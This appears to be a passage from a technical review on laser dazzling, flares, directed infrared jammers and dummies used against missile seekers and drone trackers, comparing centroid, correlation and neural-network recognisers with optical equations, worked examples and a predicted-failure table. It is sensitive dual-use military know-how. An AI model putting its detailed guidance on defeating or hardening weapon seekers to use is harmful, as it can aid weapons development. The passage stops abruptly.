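# Laser dazzling and infrared countermeasures against learned electro-optical target recognition

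## How seekers and drones find targets, and how light is used against them

Electro-optical target recognition uses a visible or infrared camera and image processing to find and identify objects such as aircraft, ships and vehicles. In a guided weapon, the seeker is the sensor and processor that find the target and steer the weapon towards it. A drone that attacks by camera carries cheaper versions of both parts. For decades, engineers wrote the processing rules by hand. These algorithms, called classical trackers, rely on contrast, a centroid or template correlation. Engineers increasingly use a learned recogniser instead, which is a neural network trained on images to detect, classify or track targets.

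People who expect to be targeted try to spoil the image with lasers that temporarily blind the camera, flares, infrared jamming beams and dummies. Engineers were developing flares and infrared jammers by the late 1960s, decades before neural networks became the usual tool for recognising objects in images, and they designed both to exploit the weaknesses of seekers that formed no image. The effect of such countermeasures on a learned recogniser therefore has to be tested by experiment.

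### Wavebands and seekers

A visible-light camera records mostly reflected light, at wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, so it gives fine detail by day and little at night. Infrared cameras can record the heat radiation that warm objects emit. Hotter objects emit stronger radiation that peaks at a shorter wavelength, so two infrared bands matter: mid-wave infrared (MWIR, about 3–5 micrometres) and long-wave infrared (LWIR, about 8–12 micrometres). According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a thousand papers, MWIR brings out an aircraft's exhaust plume, while LWIR brings out its skin, which is warm from fast flight.

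The target supplies the radiation, so the seeker does not need to emit any. White (2012) points out in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy textbook, that a radar has to illuminate an aircraft and may alert the crew by doing so, while a heat-seeking missile gives no such warning. Almost all anti-aircraft missiles in 2012 worked in the mid-wave band, which White defines more widely, as about 1.5 to 6 micrometres. None worked in the LWIR, though White expected better detector arrays to change that.

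A sensor's waveband also determines which light can harm it. The source has to be in-band, meaning the sensor is built to detect its wavelength. A green laser that whites out a daylight camera ordinarily does not affect the picture from an LWIR imager.

The first heat-seeking missiles used a single detector behind a telescope and formed no image. A reticle, a disc with transparent and opaque sectors, spun in front of the detector and chopped the target's light into pulses. The timing of the pulses relative to the disc's rotation gave the target's direction from the axis, and a servo turned the optics until the target was centered. Designers divided the clear part of the disc into narrow spokes, each about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft. These spokes chop the light of a small source completely, whereas a sunlit cloud spreads over several spokes at once and produces a much weaker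 signal. The arrangement was cheap and worked, but it combined the light from everything in the field of view into one electrical signal.

Later seekers swept a small field of view over the scene, first in circles and then in more elaborate patterns, and gained spatial detail with each step. They were followed by seekers with a staring array, a grid of detectors at the focus of the optics, like the chip in a digital camera. These seekers read the target's direction from where its image falls on the grid. The American AIM-9X, the British ASRAAM and the Israeli Python-5 missiles all use them. Guidance has changed less. The missile turns to keep the bearing to the target constant, which puts it on a collision course, a method called proportional navigation.

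An imaging seeker may have a poor image of its target. The optics society SPIE defines a small infrared target as one that typically spans less than 9 by 9 pixels. Another definition that Bouwmans and colleagues report sets the limit at 0.12% of the image, or about 80 pixels in a 256 by 256 frame. An aircraft that small in the image is a blob with hardly any outline or texture. Much of a learned recogniser's potential advantage over a classical tracker comes from knowledge of shape, so the advantage should grow as the weapon approaches and more of the target's shape becomes visible.

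### Classical trackers

A contrast tracker detects places that differ from their surroundings. It moves a small window, commonly between 3 by 3 and 15 by 15 pixels, across the frame and compares the window's centre with its rim. A small hot object on a smooth sky gives a high value, but so does the edge of a cloud. These filters tend to strengthen edges that aren't part of a target, which produces false alarms in cluttered scenes.

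A centroid tracker applies a brightness threshold, usually inside a gate, a window around the target's expected position. It then aims at the brightness-weighted centre of the pixels above the threshold. The offset of that point from the middle of the picture is the steering error. The method is fast and needs no model of the target's appearance, but it depends on the threshold separating target from background. If a second bright object enters the gate, the weighted centre moves towards it and may fall on empty sky between the two. The old reticle seeker behaved in much the same way because it also merged all sources into one direction.

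Correlation trackers store a template, a small picture of the target, and find where the current image matches it best. *Implementation of an Onboard Visual Tracking System with Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2012) describes a version for a small drone at 600 feet. The program slides the template over the frame and computes a score at every position, from −1 for complete disagreement to +1 for a perfect match. On earlier flight videos, a score of 0.9 or higher indicated a true match. Before comparing the template with a patch of the frame, the program subtracts the average brightness from each and normalises the result. Brightening the whole scene evenly therefore hardly changes the score, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. If every pixel in a patch reaches its limit, the pattern that the template should match is lost.

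The target also turns and appears larger as the weapon approaches, so the tracker has to update its template. Each update can include a little background, and over many frames the template may drift off the target. The doctoral thesis *Adaptive edge enhanced correlation based robust and real time visual tracking framework* aims to correct this and other faults of traditional correlation trackers. A countermeasure that degrades the image for a second could in principle cause lasting template drift if the tracker keeps updating from the degraded frames.

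### Learned recognisers

A neural detector takes in an image as a grid of numbers and puts out a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. It does this with many layers of small filters. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges and spots, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns such as wheels, turrets and hulls. The last part of the network proposes boxes for each region of the image. Each proposal gives the box's position, width and height, a score for how likely it is to hold an object, and a score for each class. A final step drops low-scoring proposals and keeps one box where several cover the same object. During training, engineers show the network thousands of images with the correct boxes marked, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the filters until the output is close to the marks.

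In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) distinguish detection, which finds and locates an object, from recognition, which also assigns it to a class, such as tank or pickup truck. Their detector is a modified version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors that produce all their boxes in a single pass. They trained it on MWIR images of four vehicles, taken by day and night at ranges of 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres. They scored it by mAP50, the mean average precision when a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The score was 99.6% on other images from the same ranges, but fell to 37.7% at 3.0 kilometres, a range absent from the training set.

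The score fell very unevenly, to 62.2% for the T-72 tank but only 16.3% for the pickup truck, a difference Safdar and colleagues attribute to the tank's greater size and heat. They suggest that the general drop came from the targets' smaller scale, the changed clutter and the loss of visible structure. The 99.6% probably overstates the detector's performance, since neighbouring frames in the minute-long videos closely resemble each other. The drop matters more for what follows, because half a kilometre of extra range removed most of the score without any laser or flare.

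Trackers commonly run a detector on every frame and link the bounding boxes from one frame to the next. *Survey on Reconnaissance Autonomous Robotic Systems for Disaster Management* describes this approach for rescue robots, with two ways to link the boxes. Optical flow estimates how each part of the picture has moved since the last frame. A Kalman filter predicts the object's next position from its past motion and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If the detector misses a few frames, the filter can continue the track using predictions alone.

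Another design does not use a fixed list of classes. The operator or a detector marks an object once, and the tracker then searches each new frame for whatever resembles it. Classical and learned trackers of this kind work similarly. *Analysis of Class-Agnostic Single-Object Tracking Methods*, by Shcherbatiuk and Maslii, compares four such trackers for uses that include unmanned platforms. The four range from a correlation filter, a descendant of template matching, to MMTrack, which combines vision with language. The learned trackers use a network to turn the marked object and the new frame into features and compare those, whereas a correlation tracker compares raw pixels.

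Real systems can combine these methods. A neural detector may pass its bounding boxes to a Kalman filter much like those of the 1970s, and a weapon may use a contrast method at long range and a neural network at short range. A report that "the AI lost the target" therefore leaves unclear which component failed. The research literature also does not show which methods are in service. Deep networks make up about 64% of the methods that Bouwmans and colleagues classify (558, against 316 older ones), but the same survey finds that most of them still need work before they can run in real time on deployed hardware.

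### What each countermeasure does to the image

A dazzler is a bright light, usually a laser, pointed at the camera at a wavelength the camera detects. Each pixel collects charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, up to a limit. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) models a camera whose pixels each hold up to 25,500 electrons. A pixel that is full is saturated, and it reads its maximum value whatever lies behind the glare. The lens focuses the laser to a small point, but diffraction and scattering in the glass spread some of its light much further, so a strong beam saturates a disc of pixels and surrounds it with haze and streaks.

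Dazzle is a temporary loss of image information without damage to the sensor. Ritt (2023), in *Laser Safety*, expresses its severity as the diameter of the dazzled spot divided by the length of the sensor's longer side. At a level of 0.5, the spot covers only about a fifth of the pixels on a square sensor. A target elsewhere in the frame may remain visible, so the spot's position matters as much as its size.

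The haze around the disc can also matter. Photographers call such streaks and halos lens flare, which is unrelated to the flares that aircraft drop. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* shows one detector's results on a single scene with the lens flare in different places, and the detection scores shift with its position. This evidence comes from road scenes and involves no weapon, but it suggests that a network's output can change even when the object is still visible.

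Unlike dazzle, damage is permanent. For silicon sensors, the kind in ordinary visible-light cameras, Peng and colleagues put the damage threshold six to nine orders of magnitude above the saturation threshold. That ratio may not hold for infrared seekers, which use other detector materials. *Estimation of Lens Stray Light* includes thermal imagers among the systems that a laser of suitable wavelength can incapacitate by dazzle or damage. But Ritt developed the exposure calculations for visible light, found signs that they also hold in the near and short-wave infrared, and could not confirm that they hold in the mid-wave or long-wave infrared. A ruined sensor deprives classical trackers and neural networks alike of usable images, so a comparison between them has to be based on dazzle.

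A flare is a burning or hot object that an aircraft or ship releases as a false infrared target. It adds a second bright source to the image but leaves the target's own pixels unchanged. Against a reticle seeker, the flare outshines the aircraft in the seeker's waveband and then moves away from it, so that the merged signal follows the flare. Most of the infrared missiles that White describes could not search for a lost target after launch, so the engagement was over once the aircraft had left the field of view.

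Seeker designers looked for differences between flares and aircraft. A conventional flare is much hotter than an aircraft, so it emits more of its radiation at short wavelengths, which a seeker can detect by comparing two wavebands. A flare also lights up suddenly. An imaging seeker can also use the size, shape and motion of each bright object. A learned recogniser could in principle combine all these clues, but if its training images include few flares, it has had little chance to learn what distinguishes them.

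Directed infrared countermeasures (DIRCM) developed from lamps used to jam reticle seekers. A reticle seeker determines direction from the timing of pulses, so a lamp on the aircraft that flashes in a suitable rhythm can add false pulses and shift the apparent target to one side. Early jammers sent this light in all directions, and the lamps became too weak when seekers moved to longer wavelengths and to scans that viewed the target only part of the time. A DIRCM system concentrates the power by using a turret to point a modulated infrared beam, today usually a laser, at the incoming missile's seeker. This requires reliable missile warning and very accurate pointing.

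An imaging seeker finds direction from where light falls on its array. It has no reticle or pulse timing to falsify, and the jamming beam comes from the aircraft itself, so modulating the beam loses most of its purpose and the main remaining effect is dazzle. A beam strong enough to blot out much of the frame may make the tracker lose the aircraft. A weaker beam may only mark the aircraft's position with a bright spot, which a missile could exploit by home-on-jam, or steering towards the source of the jamming. In a 2012 textbook, White expected missile designers to adopt home-on-jam and hardening against laser pulses. White also wrote that DIRCM might prove more effective against advanced imaging missiles, particularly with stronger lasers, but that much testing would be required. These expectations are in tension, and physics alone does not determine which holds for a given seeker.

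A dummy adds a plausible target, such as an inflatable tank or a mock-up with a heat source where the engine should be. The sensor works perfectly and produces an accurate image of the dummy. A centroid tracker registers the dummy as another warm patch and responds only to its brightness. A learned recogniser compares it with the shapes from its training, so it should reject a crude imitation but may well accept a good one with a high score. The nearest published work on infrared detection deals with natural look-alikes. *CCDNet (2026)* names two major unresolved problems in finding small infrared targets: camouflage, where the target blends into its background, and interference from distractors. This work bears only loosely on dummies, because small blobs in clutter differ considerably from a life-size decoy at close range.

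### Two questions for the tester

There are reasons to expect learned recognisers to fail differently from classical trackers. A centroid tracker's error depends on the brightness and position of whatever is inside the gate, and an engineer can calculate it by hand. A network's error depends on its training images, and small changes that a person would ignore may shift its scores. But a network might recognise half a tank beside a dazzled patch where a template no longer matches. The result at 3.0 kilometres is a warning about method. A detector may do badly in a dazzled scene simply because the scene is unfamiliar, and only a comparison with the same scene undazzled can separate this effect from that of the dazzling. A fair comparison also needs a classical tracker that works on the same frames.

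Painting a white disc on a stored photograph and running a detector on it is easy, but this does not reproduce how a laser affects a seeker in flight. The glare from a real laser depends on the optics, the exposure time and the angle of the beam. The seeker also steers, and each turn changes the next image, so an error in one frame can grow or die away in later frames. White describes a similar trade-off in tests with actual missile seekers. A captive seeker on the ground or under an aircraft views a real aircraft and real flares but hardly closes the distance, while a simulation closes the distance but is only as good as its validation.

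The published evidence comes from optical and algorithmic models, laser bench measurements, neural network experiments, simulated engagements, trials with seeker hardware and combat reports. Some of the hardware trials are hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real seeker views a projected scene that responds to its steering.

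## What optical and algorithmic models predict

Predicting how a laser affects a seeker takes two steps. The first uses optics and detector physics to calculate the image, and the second calculates the aim point that the tracking algorithm derives from it. Physicists have modelled the first step in detail for visible-light cameras and compared the results with measurements. The second step is simple arithmetic for a centroid tracker and manageable for a correlation tracker. Nobody can calculate it by hand for a neural network with millions of learned parameters, so predictions about networks rest on reasoning from their design.

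### How the lens spreads laser light

A lens spreads the light from a point into a pattern called the point spread function, which has a very bright centre and faint wings. Schleijpen, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2007), in *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras*, derived an expression for dazzle from this function and used it to estimate how much laser power would saturate a whole detector array. Benoist and Schleijpen (2014), in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, wrote a program that predicts the over-exposed area from the properties of the lens and sensor and the irradiance (optical power per unit area) at the front of the lens.

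Such programs add up the light over every pixel. In *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, Ritt (2019) sought equations that a non-specialist could solve by hand, and modeled the light on the sensor as the sum of diffracted and scattered light.

Diffraction comes from the edge of the lens opening and produces a small bright disc surrounded by rings. For green light of 532 nanometres and an f-number of 2 (the focal length divided by the width of the opening), the first dark ring has a radius of 1.3 micrometres, so the whole disc fits inside a typical pixel. The pixels cannot resolve the rings, and vibration and turbulence blur them further. Ritt therefore uses their average brightness. If the laser is so far away that its beam covers the lens evenly, the average at a distance r from the centre of the spot is

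E_d(r) = P·T·λ·F / (π³·r³)

Here P is the laser power entering the lens, T the fraction the lens transmits, λ the wavelength and F the f-number. The diffracted light falls as 1/r³, so doubling the distance from the centre cuts it to an eighth.

Scatter comes from the slight roughness of every glass surface. For the same distant laser, the equation is

E_s(r) = (P·T·N·b₀ / f²) · [1 + (r / (f·l))²]^(s/2)

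where N is the number of glass surfaces and f the focal length. The other three numbers describe the glass: b₀ is the strength of the scatter at small angles, l the angle at which it begins to fall off, and s the steepness of the fall. Manufacturers rarely publish them, so Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle measured them for the 2020 part of *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*. They shone lasers of four wavelengths into seven camera lenses and recorded the light behind each lens with a camera. The centre of the spot was about a hundred million times as bright as the outer parts, whereas a camera covers a ratio of only about a thousand in one exposure. They therefore took eight images for each setting, with different exposure times and laser powers, and joined the curves. The lenses were similar enough to justify one generic set of values: s = −1.86, b₀ = 6.92 per steradian and l = 2.04 milliradians.

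Scatter sets the size of a large dazzle spot because scattered light falls off more slowly with distance from the centre than diffracted light. For a 100-millimetre lens at an f-number of 4, with 14 glass surfaces and pixels 5.5 micrometres wide, the equations with these values give about 47 times as much diffracted light as scattered light ten pixels from the centre. At 200 pixels the scattered light is about 8 times as strong as the diffracted light, and at 1,000 pixels about 50 times. The lens scatters only about 2.5% of the laser light in total, but this light saturates pixels far from the centre, while most of the diffracted light lands close to the centre, where the pixels are already saturated.

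Ritt compared the 2019 equations with images from an earlier dazzle experiment. In one series with a blue laser, the spot measured 8 pixels in radius at an irradiance of 0.05 microwatts per square centimetre. Diffraction alone predicted 11 pixels, and scatter alone predicted no spot. At 15.8 microwatts per square centimetre, the measured radius was 152 pixels. Diffraction alone predicted 77, scatter alone 148, and the two together 156. The combined prediction was close, considering that the scatter values came from other lenses.

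The calculated radius matches the measured radius less closely in the upper part of the series. As irradiance rose from 7.9 to 31.5 microwatts per square centimetre, the measured radius grew from 103 to 232 pixels, but the calculated radius grew only from 118 to 206. Ritt used a preliminary slope of −2.5. The later value of −1.86 makes the calculated spot grow faster, which would remove much of the difference.

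The slope also affects how quickly the dazzled area grows with irradiance. If diffraction alone determined the spot's size, its diameter would grow with the cube root of the irradiance, a rule that *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* takes from earlier studies of infrared imagers. The saturated area would then grow as the irradiance to the power 0.67. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculated a similar power of 0.64 in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, for lasers too close for the usual long-distance approximation. Where scatter dominates, a slope of −1.86 gives a power of about 1.08. Extending a rule from small spots to large ones will therefore tend to underestimate the dazzled area.

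In the 2022 part of *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*, Schwarz, Ritt and Eberle checked the model against optical design software that traces many thousands of rays through a lens. The two agreed very well for a simple two-element lens. For a more complex 35-millimetre camera lens, the model predicted somewhat too much light at low f-numbers and too little at high ones. The software used the same scatter law and values as the model, so the comparison did not test these independently. Schwarz, Ritt and Eberle left experimental validation of the generic values to later work.

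The simulated laser also shone straight down the axis of a clean lens. Light from the side can strike the housing, and a dirty or scratched seeker window should scatter more. The results are harder still to extend to the infrared. Ritt cites a finding that the rule for converting scatter values from one wavelength to another works roughly in the visible but fails in the far infrared. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Research on laser jamming model of infrared imaging system*, modeled an infrared camera, including the beam's passage through the air, and their simulated images were consistent with those from a laser experiment.

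### Full pixels, clipping and read-out

The irradiance that just fills a pixel follows from counting photons. In the notation of Peng and colleagues, who model a camera in order to design protective optics for it, the saturation irradiance is

I_sat = e_sat·h·c / (λ·t·Δx²·Q_e)

where e_sat is the number of electrons that a pixel can hold, h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light, t the exposure time and Δx the width of a pixel. Q_e is the quantum efficiency, the fraction of arriving photons that release an electron. Their camera has pixels 2.9 micrometres wide that hold 25,500 electrons, with an efficiency of 0.56 and an exposure of 0.1 seconds. It takes about 45,500 photons to fill such a pixel. A photon at 532 nanometres carries 3.73 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the pixel needs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Dividing by the pixel's area and the exposure time gives about 0.02 watts per square metre at the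 sensor.

With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the threshold is 100 times higher, about 2 watts per square metre. But the shorter exposure also collects only a hundredth of the light from the scene, so the ratio of continuous laser light to scene light stays the same at every pixel. The camera regains the pixels that the haze had saturated, provided the scene is bright enough to register in so short a time.

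Light from the scene also uses some of each pixel's capacity. Automatic exposure usually sets the average pixel at about half its maximum, so Ritt halves the saturation threshold, to 0.01 watts per square metre for the camera above.

These figures apply at the sensor, behind the lens. Peng and colleagues model a lens with an opening 11 millimetres wide and a focal length of 110 millimetres. If it focused perfectly, the centre of the laser spot would be about 2.6 million times as intense as the beam entering the lens. A few pixels therefore saturate long before the laser hides a noticeable part of the picture.

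The rest of the chain converts charge into pixel values. In the simulation by Peng and colleagues, photons arrive at random, some release electrons, and the pixel loses every electron above 25,500. The camera multiplies the remaining electron count by a gain of 0.37 and rounds the result, so a full pixel reads about 9,435, although the 16-bit output can go up to 65,535. Software that looked for saturated pixels only at the top of that range would find none.

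The haze that a laser adds to an image can hide a target without saturating any pixels. Software could subtract an even haze but not its random noise, which grows with the square root of the number of electrons. For example, if the background gives 1,000 electrons per pixel and the target adds 100, the target's signal is about three times the noise, including the camera's read noise. If haze adds another 20,000 electrons per pixel, still below saturation, that ratio falls to about 0.7.

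The way a sensor is read out can change the pattern of dazzle in the image. Many cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor at slightly different times, so a flickering laser affects some rows and spares others. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) shows the resulting stripes in a simulation and in pictures from a real camera. *Numerical simulation of dazzling effects on CCD* (2019) distinguishes saturation of single pixels, crosstalk and saturation of the full sensor in a charge-coupled device (CCD), an older type of sensor that passes charge from pixel to pixel during read-out. According to *Saturation and Blooming*, a guide by the camera maker Photometrics, an extreme overload can make the output amplifiers collapse and produce a completely dark image. Benoist and Schleijpen's model and Ritt's equations both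 leave out the read-out circuit, so neither would predict stripes or a black frame.

### Exposure and distance as safety quantities

Laser safety rules for the human eye set a maximum exposure and a distance beyond which the beam is safe. Ritt defines similar quantities for cameras. The maximum dazzle exposure is the irradiance at the front of the lens that produces a given dazzle level, which measures spot size relative to the sensor. The nominal sensor dazzle distance is the distance from the laser at which the beam's peak irradiance falls to that exposure. Ritt defines both at the front of the lens because a user can measure irradiance there with a power meter.

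The calculated exposures were within a factor of two of the measured ones, except for very small spots. In the blue-laser series, for example, a spot 40% as wide as the sensor appeared at 15.8 microwatts per square centimetre, and the equation gives 14.8. Far from the laser, the beam's area grows with the square of the distance, so an error of a factor of two in exposure leads to an error of a factor of about 1.4 in distance, ignoring losses in the air.

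Ritt chose several simplifications to overestimate the laser's effect, since that is the better error for safety work. The distance is meant as a guide to where a camera should be safe, not as the range at which a laser defeats a seeker. It also does not account for where the target lies in the frame, so predicting a tracker's failure requires considering the algorithm as well.

### Contrast and centroid trackers

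Centroid tracking remains common in the infrared. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Automatic Coast Mode Target Tracking Based on Occlusion Awareness*, explain that air turbulence and scattering blur distant targets and make them flicker, which leaves few features to track apart from brightness.

Suppose a target covers 40 pixels at a brightness of 100 units, a flare 30 pixels away covers 10 pixels at 1,000 units, and the threshold has removed everything else. The target has a total weight of 4,000 and the flare 10,000, so the tracker's aim point, the brightness-weighted centroid, moves 30 × 10,000 / 14,000 = 21.4 pixels away from the target. If the camera clips every pixel at 255 units, the flare's weight falls to 2,550 and the error to 11.7 pixels.

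This difference may decide whether the tracker follows the target or the flare, because the tracker keeps its gate centred on the aim point. Without clipping, the target is 21.4 pixels from the centre of the gate and the flare is 8.6, so the target leaves the gate first as the two separate. With clipping, the flare is farther from the centre, at 18.3 pixels, and leaves first. Saturation can thus protect a centroid tracker from a small, very hot source, provided the source's image stays small. If glare spreads the flare's image over 40 saturated pixels, its weight rises to 10,200 and the error returns to 21.5 pixels.

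The error depends on the variant of the algorithm. *A Single Performance Characteristic for the Evaluation*, which compares seeker algorithms on synthetic image sequences, includes a binary centroid that counts every pixel above the threshold equally. This would reduce the error in the example to 6 pixels. *An adaptive tracker for ShipIR/NTCS* (Ramaswamy and Vaitekunas, 2015) describes a tracker for a simulator of ships' infrared signatures. The tracker's gate also adapts to how fast the bright area is changing. This suits a ship that grows in the image as the missile approaches, but a burst of glare might widen the gate and let in more false sources.

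A laser mounted on the target produces a saturated disc centred roughly on the target, so a centroid tracker should home on the jamming. *The disruptive impact of dynamic laser dazzling on template matching algorithms* (Lewis, Borghgraef and Vandewal, 2023) treats home-on-jam as a problem a dazzler has to overcome. If the laser is some distance from the target, the aim point should move most of the way to the laser.

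If glare fills the whole gate, every pixel has the same weight, so the centroid is the middle of the gate and the measured error is zero. The tracker holds its last direction while its output looks like perfect tracking. On the same image, a contrast tracker would respond strongly along the rim of the uniform disc and not at all inside it.

Weaker haze adds noise, which causes error in the aim point. Van Rheeden and Jones (1988) derived two statistical models of this error in *Noise effects on centroid tracker aim point estimation*, so a tester can predict it too.

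A tracker can also coast, temporarily ignoring the image and steering by the target's predicted motion. Kim and colleagues add this mode to a centroid tracker, which switches to it when an obstacle is about to hide the target and later searches for the target again. In one computer test, a target 16 pixels wide approached an obstacle of the same brightness. The estimated distance between them fell from 16 to 11 to 6 pixels, and at 6 an alarm switched the tracker to prediction.

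Coasting should help against a short dazzle, but only if an alarm triggers it. One of the two alarms in this design is meant to detect an obstacle arriving from one side, which changes the brightness of one small window beside the target and then of a second window in the same direction. A laser can change all the windows in the same frame, a pattern the alarm was not designed to detect. Coasting also becomes less accurate with time. The prediction filter allows for target manoeuvres of 3 g, and an unforeseen acceleration of that size takes an aircraft about 3.7 metres off its predicted path in half a second and 15 metres, roughly the length of a fighter, in a full second.

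### Correlation trackers

The score that a correlation tracker computes at each position is the normalised correlation:

ρ = Σ(f − f̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²]

The sums run over the pixels of the patch. f is the brightness of a pixel in the image, t is the brightness of the matching pixel in the template, and f̄ and t̄ are their averages. The numerator is large when bright parts of the patch coincide with bright parts of the template. The denominator normalises the score.

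Dazzle lowers the score in two ways. Lost pixels no longer contribute to the numerator, and the step in brightness at the edge of the saturated area adds variation to the patch that the template lacks, which increases the denominator. A simple case separates the two. Suppose that a fraction q of the patch saturates, the rest still matches perfectly, and the template's contrast is spread evenly. If the saturated pixels are k standard deviations brighter than the rest of the patch, the score becomes

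ρ = √[(1 − q) / (1 + q·k²)]

The score falls to 0.89 if a fifth of the patch turns to average grey (k = 0), but to 0.65 if only a twentieth saturates at five standard deviations above the mean. The false edge lowers the score far more than the missing pixels do, especially in low-contrast scenes, where the same glare amounts to more standard deviations. The small-drone tracker that required a score of 0.9 for a match would reject both patches. *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* found in bench tests that laser power strongly affects template matching.

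The tracker can keep following a target whose score is low, because it follows the highest score in its search area. It may lose the target if another place scores higher, for instance where the rim of the dazzle spot resembles a long edge in the template. If saturation covers the whole patch, the formula divides zero by zero, and the result depends on how the programmer handled that case. Software could leave saturated pixels out of the sums, and in the simple case above, the remaining pixels would then match perfectly again.

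A flare elsewhere in the search area should matter little, since a small round blob hardly resembles an aircraft seen at close range. A flare that overlaps the aircraft has the same effect on the score as a saturated area. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery*, call this overlap a key challenge, along with the drastic change in an aircraft's appearance with attack angle. At long range, where the aircraft also looks like a blob, a template offers much less protection against flares.

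Template drift can set in quickly. Kim and colleagues warn that blind updates during a long occlusion contaminate the stored appearance. Suppose each new template is 90% old template and 10% current image. After seven dazzled frames, about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, more than half of the template comes from dazzled images. Designers can use alternatives to a simple template, such as the matched filters that Alam and Bhuiyan (2014) review in *Trends in Correlation-Based Pattern Recognition and Tracking in Forward-Looking Infrared Imagery*.

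### Neural detectors

For a neural detector, no formula connects the dazzled area to the error. Its structure still suggests how it should fail.

Each output of three stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels, so glare far from the target should leave the target's early features unchanged. Edge filters give no response inside the saturated disc but respond strongly to its rim and any streaks. This locality is the main reason to expect a detector to withstand partial dazzle better than a correlation tracker, since every bright pixel in the image patch it matches degrades the tracker's score.

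The detector may also have learned to use the surroundings, such as a road under a vehicle. Glare that hides the road could then lower the score of a fully visible vehicle. Distant glare can also affect detection through brightness scaling. Infrared cameras commonly adjust their gain automatically, and the software may rescale each frame before passing it to the network. If the software sets the brightest pixel to 1, a target of 100 units has the value 1 when it is the brightest object in view and 0.1 when a flare of 1,000 units is also in view. The target's edges become ten times weaker, wherever the flare appears in the frame. A test that feeds stored images straight into a network would miss this effect.

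Because the detector reports only targets that score above a threshold, a gradual drop in score can make a target disappear suddenly. With a threshold of 0.5, a target whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.55 is still detected, but one that drops from 0.55 to 0.45 is lost. Misses should therefore cluster among targets that already scored low because they were small, distant or unfamiliar. The detector can also make the opposite error and mistake a rim, streak or flare for an object. How often this happens depends on whether the training images included such shapes.

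The last step of a detector, which keeps one box where several overlap, can merge two real objects. Two boxes of equal size, each 20 pixels wide and one shifted sideways by 5 pixels, share 15 of the 25 pixels of their combined width, an overlap of 60%. If the detector deletes the lower-scoring box whenever the overlap exceeds 50%, it reports an aircraft and a flare just leaving it as one object, and the remaining box may belong to either.

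A tracker that links the boxes over time can also give the target's identity to a flare or decoy. This can happen if the target turns while the filter is predicting its position through missed frames, because the flare or decoy may be closer than the target to the predicted position when detections resume. The identity switch can last much longer than the dazzle that caused it.

The errors also differ in size from a centroid tracker's. In the earlier example, the centroid tracker aimed at empty sky between the target and the flare, 21.4 pixels from the target. A detector that separates the two objects picks one of them, so its error is close to either zero or the full 30 pixels. An average over many runs would hide this difference, so a tester should look at the whole distribution of errors.

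### Predicted failures

The predictions for centroid trackers are the firmest because they can be calculated from the image. Predictions for correlation trackers depend on the template and how the software updates it, and those for neural detectors are conjectures. The entries below are hypotheses for the experiments to test. They assume an imaging seeker, so they treat the DIRCM beam as dazzle from the target itself.

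| Algorithm | Dazzle from beside the target | DIRCM beam from the target | Flare | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast tracker | False detections along the rim of the spot | Rim detected around a hidden target | Flare detected as a second target | Accepted if it stands out from its surroundings |
| Centroid tracker | Aim point moves towards the laser | Homes on the beam; apparent zero error if glare fills the gate | Aim point between target and flare | Accepted if it is bright enough |
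| Correlation tracker | Little effect until glare reaches the patch, then a sharp drop in score | Match lost; template contaminated if updates continue | Little effect until the flare overlaps the target | Accepted if it resembles the template |
| Neural detector with linked boxes | Tolerates partial cover; misses weak targets; some false boxes | Target missed once too few features remain | Merged boxes or an identity switch | A good imitation accepted with a high score |

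## Laboratory measurements of lasers against cameras and classical trackers

Researchers can test several of these predictions on an optical bench with a real laser and camera. Bench studies of dazzle have mostly used classical algorithms that extract edges or compare the image with a template, so their results provide a baseline for judging neural networks. However, the studies measure success in very different ways, which makes it hard to say how much dazzle a tracker can withstand.

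### The standard bench

The usual set-up consists of a laser, an attenuator that weakens its beam, a power meter, the camera and a scene. A beam splitter diverts a small, known share of the light to the meter, so the experimenter can monitor the power during the test. The experimenter first records the scene without the laser, then switches the laser on at its weakest setting and reduces the attenuation step by step, recording images at each step. An algorithm then searches the recorded frames for the target. Its results on the frames without laser light serve as the baseline.

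In *Evaluation of protection measures against laser dazzling for imaging sensors*, Ritt and Eberle (2017) used this method with visible light to test cameras with protective optics. The camera viewed a white board from 5.14 metres away, and the laser shone into the lens through a 15-millimetre hole in the middle of the board. Dark triangles on the board pointed up, down, left or right and formed five circles around the hole, 1 to 5 degrees from the laser as seen from the camera. A template-matching program had to find each triangle's direction. The dazzle spot grows outward from the hole as the laser power rises, so the circles show how far from the laser the program still works.

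Infrared benches have to control the laser spot on the detector just as closely. *Infrared laser irradiation breadboard* describes a bench that sets the spot's diameter, position, power and pulse timing on an MWIR array. *Dazzling sensitivity analysis of a microbolometer array* reports tests on the type of array found in uncooled thermal cameras. In *The effectiveness of amplitude modulation on the laser dazzling* (Lewis, Struyve and colleagues, 2022), curved mirrors combined the light from the laser and the target so that both appeared infinitely far away to the imager.

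The camera stands still on such benches, so they leave out the effect of steering.

### False edges and lost matches

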